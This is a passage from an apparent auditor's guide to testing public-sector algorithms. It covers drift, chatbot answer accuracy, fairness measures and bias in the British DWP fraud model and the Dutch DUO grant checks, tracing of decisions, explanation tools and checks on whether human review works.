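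The officials should not know which claims come from the control group. If they believe a claim is there only for statistics, they may check it less carefully, and the model's misses will look rarer than they are. The agency can also pay these claims before checking them, so that the test doesn't delay payment.

A random control group isn't always acceptable. A prison service, for example, wouldn't release people at random to see who reoffends. An auditor might instead compare officials who handle similar cases but release different shares of people. This evidence is weaker, because the cases may differ in ways the files don't record.

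### Testing for drift

An error rate for a whole year can hide a system that is getting worse. Suppose the auditor drew the 400 refusals evenly over the year, 100 from each quarter:

| Quarter | Refusals in the sample | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 100 | 10 |
| April–June | 100 | 12 |
| July–September | 100 | 18 |
| October–December | 100 | 24 |

The average is still 16%, but the system ends the year at 24%. The rise from 10% to 12% could easily be due to chance, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as the rise from 10% to 24% less than once in a hundred times.

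The auditor should rule out other explanations before attributing a change in results to drift. Reviewers may have become stricter over time, so the auditor should mix files from different quarters before handing them out. The agency may also have installed a new version of the model, which the auditor can check in the change log. To test whether the new version caused the change, the auditor can run the same old claims through both versions. If the results hardly differ, the claims or the rules have probably changed instead.

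Suppose parliament raised the income limit for the allowance in July. Of the 24 wrong refusals in the last quarter, 19 went to households with incomes between the old limit and the new one. The model learned from claims under the old limit and still refuses these households. The auditor can report the cause and roughly when the errors began, and recommend that the agency reopen the refusals in that income band since July.

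Agencies can watch for drift between audits by tracking figures they can measure without knowing the correct outputs, such as the share of claims refused or the average income on the forms. A sudden change in these figures is a reason to check a new sample, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Accuracy can also fall without any visible change in the figures.

Drift is harder to detect when predictions can't be checked for years. OXREC predicts reoffending within one or two years, so a full test can cover only people whom the service assessed at least two years earlier. When the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid inspected the service, the Swedish data behind OXREC were 16 to 24 years old, and the service had no plans for periodic tests. The Inspectie recommended that the service test its tools periodically and retrain OXREC.

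### Answers in free text

A refusal is either right or wrong, but a letter or a chatbot's answer can be partly right, and two quite different answers can both be good. Canada's Auditor General faced this problem in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit of the tax agency's telephone service. The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, two questions each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly.

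Six questions are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Even if they had been chosen at random from everything taxpayers ask, two right answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 4% to 78%. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that Charlie had met a 70% accuracy threshold in the agency's own testing. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would have about a 7% chance of getting two or fewer of six questions right, so the audit casts doubt on that result without refuting it.

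CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that Charlie gave correct information "about one-third of time", but six questions are too few to support that rate. It also describes Charlie as rule-based, so the test is little guide to the accuracy of the generative chatbot that replaced it in November 2025. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for parliament, the Canada Revenue Agency promised that the generative chatbot would soon cover more than 18,000 of the agency's web pages, up from 6,000. An auditor would need to check that any test of the new chatbot included questions about the added pages.

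The agency says the new chatbot was about 90% accurate before release. According to iPhone in Canada, it also said that it could not confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. But a random sample would be enough. If reviewers scored 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% right, the true figure would be within about three percentage points of that.

The Canadian auditors used a better method to test answers from human staff, and it would work equally well for a chatbot. They made 167 test calls and scored each answer separately for accuracy and completeness. An accurate answer can still leave out something the caller needs to know, such as a deadline. Of the answers about benefits, 56% were accurate but only 33% were complete.

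The choice of questions also made a large difference. Staff accurately answered only 17% of the auditors' own questions about individual taxes, but 50% of the general questions about individual taxes in a sample of recorded calls from the public. The 50% figure probably comes from very few calls. Neither result shows whether Charlie was better or worse than the staff, because the auditors did not ask both the same questions.

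The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also rescored 51 calls that the agency's quality reviewers had assessed. The reviewers had rated every business-tax call in this sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% complete. These percentages are probably based on about ten calls, but they are a good reason to check some of an agency's scores for its own answers before accepting them. One reviewer had marked a call accurate after assessing only one of the answers in it, and the others were wrong.

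For the invented agency's letter summariser, the auditor can make the scoring more consistent by writing rules before anyone sees a summary. An expert reads each sampled letter and lists the facts its summary must contain, such as a disability, a deadline or a request for an appeal. A summary fails if it omits one of these facts or states something that is not in the letter. Clumsy wording or a different order doesn't count as a failure. Two raters then score every summary independently.

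Suppose two raters score the same 200 summaries. Both pass 170, both fail 14, and they disagree about the other 16, so they agree on 92%. Some of that agreement could be chance, because most summaries are easy to pass. If each rater had failed 11% of the summaries at random, they would still have agreed on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, adjusts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance (12 percentage points) by the most that was possible (20 points). The result here is about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

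The failure rate could be from 7% to 15% until someone settles the 16 disputed summaries. A third person can do that, but the auditor should first look at what the disputed summaries have in common. If most of them concern letters that mention an illness without calling it a disability, the rule is unclear. The auditor should rewrite it and have the raters score all 200 summaries again, since the raters may also have agreed on some for the wrong reason.

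The auditor also has to choose between stored summaries and new ones. To judge last year's decisions, the raters need the summaries that officials read. New summaries show how much the results vary. If the tool summarises the same letter five times and leaves out the disability once, a claimant's chances depend partly on luck, which a single run would probably not reveal. But repeated summaries of one letter are not independent cases, so an auditor who needs 299 cases to test a limit of 1% needs 299 different letters.

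## Testing for bias

An overall error rate can hide the fact that a system makes most of its mistakes about one group of people. An auditor who suspects this has three separate questions to answer: whether the system uses a protected characteristic or a proxy for one, whether its results differ between groups, and whether the law allows any such difference.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. The IMA, a public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model after hearing concerns about discrimination. According to its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*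 (2026), officials gave the IMA confidential evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and the IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

Yet DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from the year before, shows that the model referred non-UK nationals for checks 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Both findings can be true, since one is about the model's inputs and the other is about its results. The ratio for EU citizens alone could be higher or lower, because "non-UK nationals" also includes people from outside the EU.

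### What the auditor can answer

An auditor with access to the code can list the inputs, but needs a test to find proxies. The auditor can train a small model to predict each claimant's group from the inputs. If its predictions are much better than chance, the inputs contain a proxy. The auditor then rebuilds the agency's model without the suspect variable to see what changes.

Some developers were already doing this ten years ago. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, describe interviews from late 2016 with 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies. One contractor, who had built a risk score for gang members, tried the model with and without the sensitive variables, showed the police how much those variables added and let the police decide whether to keep them.

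An auditor can usually estimate statistically whether results differ between groups, but courts and legislators decide whether a difference is justified. In British and EU law, an agency discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It discriminates indirectly if a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage, though it can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

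An auditor can't decide what is proportionate but can collect the facts a court would need, such as how much fraud the agency would miss without the disputed variable. The auditor can also report that an agency never tried to justify a difference. If the law bans an input outright, the auditor can report its use as a breach.

### Three measures that conflict

Suppose the invented benefits agency runs a fraud model on 10,000 claims from each of two groups. The model catches half of the fraud in each group:

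| Invented fraud model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 400 |
| Claims the model flags | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged claims that are innocent | 400 | 800 |
| Selection rate (flagged claims as a share of all claims) | 5% | 10% |
| False-positive rate (flagged innocent claims as a share of all innocent claims) | 4.1% | 8.3% |
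| Precision (fraudulent claims as a share of flagged claims) | 20% | 20% |

Each of the last three rows gives a possible definition of fairness. Selection rates are equal when the model flags the same share of each group. False-positive rates are equal when innocent people in each group are equally likely to be flagged. Precision is equal when a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

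This model has equal precision but fails the other two tests. The agency can truthfully say that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, even though the model is twice as likely to flag an innocent claimant in group B as one in group A.

The agency can't remove the conflict by improving its code a little, because the measures depend on each other:

false-positive rate = fraud rate / (1 − fraud rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

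For group A this gives 0.02/0.98 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.5, or 4.1%. For group B it gives 0.04/0.96 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.5, or 8.3%. Precision and recall are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the difference in their fraud rates.

If two groups have different rates of fraud, an imperfect model can't have the same precision, false-positive rate and recall in both. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). People often refer to these results together as the impossibility theorem of fairness.

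If the agency raises the cut-off for group B until the false-positive rate there is also 4.1%, the model flags 392 innocent claims in group B instead of 800, but it might catch only 130 of the 400 frauds instead of 200. Precision in group B would then rise to 25%, and two thirds of the fraud there would go undetected, compared with half in group A. Using a different cut-off for each group may also count as direct discrimination.

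Removing a proxy can narrow the gap between groups while catching almost as many frauds. Suppose the developers remove postcode and the model still flags 1,500 claims, but 600 are now in group A and 900 in group B. It catches 290 frauds instead of 300, and the false-positive rates become 5.0% and 7.5%. The agency would have to explain why catching ten more frauds justifies the wider gap, although these figures don't prove that using postcode was unlawful.

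The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results, based on the harm in question. If a flag alone delays someone's money, the false-positive rate seems the most relevant, because it measures how often innocent people face that delay. Precision matters more if officials treat a flag as evidence against the claimant.

All of this assumes that group B really has twice as much fraud. An agency that cites the theorem in its defence should be able to show where its fraud rates come from. If they come from its own past investigations, the difference between the groups may partly reflect whom it investigated.

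### How many cases the test needs

If the agency's database already holds each claimant's group and the result of each check, the auditor can use all the claims. A sample is necessary when someone has to find out these facts case by case. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of innocent cases per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it in four out of five such samples. For false-positive rates of 4% and 8%, the formula gives about 550 innocent cases in each group.

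Detecting a smaller difference takes far more cases, about 6,700 per group to tell 4% from 5%. Finding no significant difference among 100 people per group is therefore very weak evidence that no difference exists. If group B makes up 5% of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 11,000 innocent cases to include 550 from group B, so it is better to sample each group separately where possible.

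The auditor also has to know who is innocent, but nobody has checked most of the claims that the model didn't flag. When fraud is rare, assuming that all unflagged claims are innocent barely changes the false-positive rates. In the invented example, it gives 4.0% and 8.2%, compared with true rates of 4.1% and 8.3%. The same assumption would make an estimate of recall useless, because of the selective-labels problem.

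### When nobody has recorded the group

Veale and colleagues observe that research on removing bias often assumes access to sensitive data that agencies may not have. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional questions about equality, but it analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have responded. Too few of the people its model referred had answered. DWP could therefore test for bias by age, which it knows from dates of birth, but not by the other eight characteristics that British law protects.

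A **national statistics office** can often supply the missing data. The agency sends it a list of claimants and their outcomes, the office links the list to its own records of origin or disability, and the auditor gets back only totals for each group. This is probably the most accurate method, but links can fail more often for some people than for others, such as recent migrants, who may be missing from older registers. The office's categories may also differ from the law's, since a parent's country of birth is not the same as ethnic origin. Linking also reduces privacy, because another public body learns whom the agency suspected of fraud. The office may also have to withhold totals for very small groups, so the auditor can't test for bias against them.

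**Area-level data** let auditors test for bias without handling anyone's sensitive details, but don't show who in an area the model flagged. Suppose group B makes up 70% of the people in one district and 30% in another of the same size, and the model flags 8.5% of claims in the first and 6.5% in the second. These rates would result if the model flagged 10% of claims from group B and 5% from group A in both districts. They would also result if the model flagged both groups at the same rate within each district, in which case the overall rates would be 7.9% for group B and 7.1% for group A. Auditors therefore couldn't tell from the district figures whether the model flags group B twice as often as group A or only about 10% more often.

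A **survey** lets people describe themselves, but the people an agency has investigated may not want to answer its questions. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. If 30% of the flagged people in group B reply and 60% of everyone else does, the selection rates among respondents will be 5.0% and 5.3%, when the true rates are 5% and 10%. People may reply more readily to the SAI than to the agency that checked them, though the SAI then has to store sensitive answers about named people. The auditor can at least compare the share of flagged people among those who replied with the share among everyone invited.

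### The British model for benefit advances

DWP introduced its model after a wave of fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. The department has used the model since May 2022 to score new requests. If a request scores above a threshold, the department holds the payment until a caseworker reviews the request and decides whether to pay.

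UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an earlier report on the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts, in which the National Audit Office warned of an inherent risk of bias. At the time, the department was running a weekly fairness analysis because there was some evidence of bias towards older claimants.

DWP did a further analysis in February 2024 but did not publish it, because it thought the details would help fraudsters. In its annual report, DWP said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

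The charity Public Law Project and the department drew opposite conclusions from these disparities, and both went too far. The charity wrote in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* that the system had discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. A disparity alone doesn't establish discrimination in law. But others couldn't check the department's reassurance while it kept the figures secret.

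In January 2025 parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the department to share its results. The department briefed members in private in June, and in July it published a new assessment covering the year to March 2025. It took every request the model had scored, picked one at random for anyone who had made several, and calculated two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred people in the group with how often it referred people in a comparison group. The second compares how often those referrals were correct. The department counted a referral as correct if a caseworker refused the payment. It called a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

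| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of referrals | Ratio of correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often for the older group. For people aged 66 and over, the ratio of referrals was 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

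The department published no actual referral rates, but that extreme ratio limits how high they could have been. No group's rate can exceed 100%, so the rate for people aged 35 to 44 can't have been above about 2%, and the model referred at most about 6% of those aged 55 to 65.

It published no false-positive rates either, but the rates for UK and non-UK nationals can be roughly compared. Most requests are genuine, and referrals of non-UK nationals were right about as often as referrals of UK nationals. A non-UK national with a genuine request was therefore probably about 2.3 times as likely to face a check as a UK national with one.

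The department counted a result as good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1, which is a weak test. Couples passed because both of their ratios were below 1, yet a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a referral of a single person. That was the worst result for precision apart from the tiny oldest group. Non-UK nationals failed, although the model's precision for them was nearly equal. If they did make 2.27 times as many fraudulent requests, a model with equal precision and equal recall would produce figures like these. An auditor should therefore look at the size of each ratio and ask which definition of fairness the department intended.

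In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (October 2025), the National Audit Office welcomed the greater openness. It reported that the model was over-referring older claimants and non-UK nationals, the two disparities the department had highlighted. The report did not mention couples. The auditors relied on the department's analysis and published no statistical test of their own.

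DWP's classification of nationality is also worth checking with a lawyer. The department treated nationality as a characteristic that the Equality Act 2010 mentions but does not protect, and the National Audit Office also listed it as non-protected. But section 9 of the Act defines race, a protected characteristic, as including nationality. If that definition applies here, the department had evidence on two protected characteristics but described one of them as non-protected.

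The department justified continuing to use the model by pointing out that a person makes every decision and that the median delay for a genuine request is one day. It also found the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It described that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is unclear. If half the sample had been high-risk, the result could not have been above 2. The department presumably took the same fraction of each kind or weighted the results, and an auditor should ask which.

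The benefits appear small. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. A court judging whether that is proportionate would also want to know how many people with genuine requests had to find extra evidence, but the fairness assessment does not give the number.

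DWP promised to retrain the model and test it again. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (July 2026) covers how much the department overpays and doesn't discuss machine learning. The office's newest report on the department, *DWP's approach to innovation* (21 October 2026), looks more broadly at how the department tries out new ideas. It finds valuable experiments but inconsistent use of good practice.

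The department may soon use AI where a wrong flag could harm people much more than a day's delay does. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Until now it has chosen these claims with simple rules or at random, and in 2024–25 about 80% of the claims staff reviewed were correct. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and the department can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, also reports disparities in several of the department's pilot models.

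### The Dutch checks on student grants

The Netherlands pays close attention to bias in fraud checks because of its childcare-benefits scandal. The tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Its risk model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parliament then told ministries and agencies to find out whether they used indicators of origin, such as nationality or birthplace, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*.

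A search for such indicators could easily have missed the problem at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more than those who live at home, and DUO checked whether they really had moved out. It gave each student a risk score, which was higher for those who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents. Staff then decided whom to visit.

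None of these criteria mentions origin, but distance from the parents' home acted as a proxy for it, because students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, as NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains. Distance still seems a sensible clue, since a student who claims to live two streets from home may have less reason to move out. Staff also considered whether someone lived in a student house. Living with a brother or an aunt counted as a risk, DutchNews.nl (2024) reports, although the law entitled those students to the higher grant.

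Lawyers were the first to notice possible bias in DUO's fraud checks. DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023) reports that journalists spoke to 32 lawyers who had worked on 376 cases. Students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases about repaying the grant, and students won one case in four, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. These figures cover only students who went to court. Nobody could calculate selection rates without knowing how many students of each background DUO had checked.

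The education minister suspended the risk profiles and ordered random checks. The accounting firm PwC then investigated and concluded in March 2024 that the process had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. PwC had no hard data on students' origin at that point, and investigators had relied on last names and their own assessments. This method can put a student with a Dutch father and a Surinamese mother in the wrong group.

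Statistics Netherlands supplied better evidence in May 2024. According to *DUO CUB*, an online timeline of the case, the statistics office gave DUO and the research organisation Algorithm Audit group totals on the migration background of more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022. The totals covered several steps of the process, so the analysts could compare students with similar risk scores.

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among low-risk students, those of non-European descent got more visits than others. If the score alone had caused the disparity, students with similar scores should have had similar chances of a visit, so the staff's choices after scoring probably added to it. Staff also looked at family ties and housing, so this does not prove that they chose students because of their origin.

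The minister accepted that DUO's process had been discriminatory and apologised. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory check was invalid, according to *DUO CUB*. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that the data protection authority found in November that DUO had broken the GDPR. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had given some students higher risk scores without proper justification and had never evaluated how well the algorithm worked. An auditor could have reported both failings years earlier without data on students' origin.

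### Bias before and after the model

As the first section described, a model built on records of uneven checks can send officials back to the same neighbourhoods. Suppose the invented agency serves two districts, East and West, each with 10,000 claims, of which 3% are fraudulent. Officials used to check 2,000 randomly chosen claims a year in East and 1,000 in West. They found 60 frauds in East and 30 in West. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as honest, their data show twice as much fraud in East as in West.

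The model then sends two thirds of next year's 3,000 checks to East, where officials find another 60 frauds, and the remaining third to West, where they find another 30. The new results seem to confirm the old ones. If the auditor tests the model on the same records, it will look accurate, because the test data contain the same mistake.

Dividing the number of frauds by the number of checks reveals the error, because officials found fraud in 3% of the claims they checked in each district. These rates are comparable only because officials chose the claims at random. If they had picked suspicious-looking claims in West but not in East, the agency would need a new random sample from both. Policing carries the same risk because police records partly reflect where officers have patrolled, so the lack of a bias check on the Dutch police's crime forecasts was a serious gap.

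How the records define fraud also matters. DWP treats every refusal by a caseworker as a correct referral and feeds the results of reviews back into its algorithm. People whom the model refers have to find extra evidence. If someone with a genuine request can't produce a document in time and a caseworker refuses them, the refusal counts as a successful detection. If this happened more often to people who speak little English, the next version of the model would learn to refer more of them, and its measured precision for that group would be too high.

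The department does have safeguards against bias among its caseworkers. It mixes control cases with the high-risk ones and does not tell caseworkers the risk score or whether the model made the referral. This should stop them from simply agreeing with the model, but they could still treat two claimants differently because of something else in the file, such as a name.

To find bias that enters after a flag, the auditor has to follow both groups through every step. Suppose the invented agency has another model that chooses claimants for home visits, and each group again has 10,000 claimants:

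| Invented home visits | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants the model flags | 500 | 500 |
| Claimants whom officials visit | 150 | 300 |
| Claimants who lose the benefit | 30 | 90 |
| Claimants who get it back on appeal | 3 | 27 |

A test of the model alone would show equal selection rates, and auditors might clear the system. But officials visited twice as many flagged people in group B, and after a visit they stopped the benefit in 30% of cases, compared with 20% in group A. Appeals reversed 30% of the decisions in group B and 10% in group A. This suggests that officials accepted weaker evidence against people in group B, though those people may also have had better help with their appeals.

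The auditor can test this by removing names and other signs of origin from a random sample of visit reports and asking independent staff to decide the cases again. If the gap between the groups shrinks, the officials' judgement probably caused part of it. The choice of whom to visit needs a separate check, starting with the instructions officials received. If managers told them to begin with people who live near relatives, the proxy is in that instruction, and removing variables from the model won't get rid of it.

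## Tracing decisions and testing human review

Totals for each group can show that officials treated people differently, but not what went wrong in a particular case. To find that out, the auditor follows one decision from the application to the letter the claimant received.

Suppose the invented benefits agency pays a childcare supplement to households that earn no more than €2,400 a month. A machine-learning model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the household doesn't qualify. At 0.70 or above the system recommends refusal, and an official makes the decision. The auditor picks one refusal and asks for the record that each step should have left:

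| Record | What it contains in the invented case | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The form gives an income of €1,900 a month, and the tax record gives €2,600 | Whether these are the values the model received that day |
| Model version | Version 4.2 | Whether managers had approved it |
| Score | 0.80 | Whether the same version and inputs give 0.80 again |
| Threshold | 0.70 | Who set it, and when |
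| Official's action | Accepted the recommendation after 40 seconds without opening the payslips | Whether the official had the time, the documents and the authority to disagree |
| Reason given | The letter says the household's income is above the limit | Whether the law allows refusal on this ground and the file supports it |
| Appeal | The claimant won after seven weeks | Whether the agency looked for other claims with the same fault |

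The technical records are all in order, but the refusal was wrong because the tax record was a year old and included wages from a job the claimant had since lost. If all the agency's systems use the same case number, the auditor can search for other refusals that relied on tax records of that age.

The agency has to store the inputs as the model received them. If it kept only a link to the tax database, the auditor would rerun the claim with the corrected income and might get a score of 0.25. The official would then appear to have refused a claim that the system had recommended approving.

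De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child abuse and neglect. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. The researchers could calculate the correct scores, but they could not recreate the fault. They knew what staff had seen only because the scores shown at the time were still on record.

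Tracing is slow, so an auditor might trace only 25 randomly chosen refusals. If the agency can't identify the model version used for six of them (24%), the problem is probably common, although the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The auditor can find decisions that the file doesn't support by working back from decision letters, but has to start from applications to find claims that never got a decision.

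### Records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process "reviewable" if the people who run it keep the records that others need to assess it. They divide the process into four stages:

- commissioning, which covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and procurement
- model building, from data collection to testing
- decision-making, which covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision
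- investigation, which covers audits and disclosure.

The idea comes from English administrative law. A court that reviews an official's decision mostly examines how it was made, not whether the outcome was right. It checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts and made the decision personally. Judges developed these tests for human decision-makers, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. A reviewer can apply most of them to an automated decision without understanding the model, by checking which factors the developers chose, which data went in and what the official did with the result.

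In the invented case, an explanation of the model would correctly show that the gap between the two incomes raised the score, but the fault lay outside the model. The commissioning papers might show that managers accepted year-old tax records because newer ones cost more. The operating records show that the official didn't open the payslips. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start outside the model, in its purpose, the assumptions behind it or how people use it. They also object that explanations put the burden on the person affected, who has to understand a model before challenging it.

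The records have to show what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. A manual that tells officials to open the payslips is not evidence that they do. Still, recording everything creates a large store of personal data and may make it hard for an auditor to find the few entries that matter. But incomplete records can mislead an investigator about where a fault lies. If this agency logged the model's work in detail but barely logged the officials' work, an investigator would probably blame the model.

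*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* proposes a framework but reports no results from any agency that has tried it, so the cost of these records and the number of faults they would expose are still unknown. The framework is also based on English law, which has no general duty to give reasons. In a country like Norway, where a decision must state the rules and facts behind it, an auditor needs the process records and must also check the stated reasons.

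### What explanation tools show

Some tools estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The best known are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula describes the model only near that case. Because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run can give somewhat different contributions for each input.

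SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It starts from the average score and calculates how the expected score changes as it adds the inputs one at a time. The order of the inputs can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

Suppose the childcare model used only two inputs, the gap between declared and recorded income and a recent change of address:

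| What is known about the invented claim | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.20 |
| Income gap only | 0.50 |
| Change of address only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the income gap comes first, it adds 0.30 (from 0.20 to 0.50). If it comes second, it adds 0.50 (from 0.30 to 0.80). Its contribution is the average, 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the change of address. Together with the starting point of 0.20, the contributions add up to the score of 0.80.

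The contributions depend on the comparison group. If the agency compared this claimant only with others who had recently moved, the starting point would be 0.30, the income gap would contribute 0.50 and the change of address would contribute nothing. Each set of figures is correct for its comparison group. An agency that wanted to play down its use of addresses could choose the second group, so the auditor should ask which group it used and why.

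These figures are evidence about the model. If the change of address contributes heavily in thousands of cases, an auditor may want to test whether it acts as a proxy for migration background. But a contribution of 0.40 doesn't show that the income gap was real or why the official refused the claim.

The tool's output also doesn't give a legal reason for refusing a claim. The law in this example allows the agency to refuse households that earn more than €2,400. A mismatch between two records only justifies asking which one is right, and moving house is not a ground for refusal. If the agency pasted the tool's output into its letters, it would explain the score accurately without giving claimants a lawful reason for the decision.

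Some agencies choose models that are easier to explain. The head of analytics at one tax agency told Veale et al. that colleagues were more willing to support a model when they could see its logic, and a counterpart at another described a similar need. Both agencies could have built more complex models but often chose not to. Many of the systems they deployed were logistic regressions or random forests. An auditor can read the weights of a logistic regression directly, but would usually need a tool to explain a score from a random forest, because it combines many decision trees.

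Explaining a system's recommendations may not make officials better at reviewing them. *'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. Explanations had no effect on how far the officers trusted the system's recommendations, and they tended to follow advice that matched their own intuition.

### What agreement rates and timings can show

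Where the law or agency policy requires a person to review each recommendation, the auditor has to find out whether the review catches errors. But a brief on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) notes a lack of research and guidance on what human oversight should look like in practice.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, is the easiest figure to get, but it doesn't show how many errors officials miss. Suppose the childcare system makes 10,000 recommendations a year and officials reject 200 of them, an override rate of 2%. If those 200 were the system's only errors, review worked perfectly. But the rate would also be 2% if the system made 1,000 errors and officials caught 200 and missed the other 800.

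Officials can also agree with a recommendation they never relied on. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which models how judges use risk scores, makes the point that a judge's decisions match the algorithm at least as often as the judge follows it. Suppose officials follow the recommendation automatically in a share *r* of cases and think for themselves in the rest, where they would agree with it in a share *a*. Then:

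agreement rate = r + (1 − r) × a

If officials thinking for themselves would agree with the AI 90% of the time, an agreement rate of 98% means that they follow it automatically in 80% of cases. If they would agree 98% of the time anyway, they may not be following it automatically at all. An auditor can't tell which is true from the agreement rate alone.

Overrides can still point to problems. If three of 40 officials make nearly all of them, the other 37 may not be reviewing much. The auditor should also find out how hard it is for an official to disagree with the tool. In Allegheny County, for instance, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the tool's strongest recommendations.

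Auditors can learn more from the time spent per case if they know how long a proper review takes. If an experienced reviewer needs five minutes to read a file and the median official accepts a refusal after 40 seconds, most officials can't be reading everything. Timings can mislead, since an official may have read the file earlier or left it open while doing something else. A log showing that officials opened the payslips in only 12% of refusals on income grounds would be stronger evidence. Officials may be rushing because of a management target, since a target of 200 claims in an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each.

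Interviews can explain such figures but can't replace them, because people don't always know how they use a score. Recorded discussions are better evidence than interviews. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' meetings. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. They justified departing from a score by saying that the algorithm overemphasised the past and particular risk factors. An auditor could therefore check cases with extreme scores first, since those scores are the most likely to influence officials.

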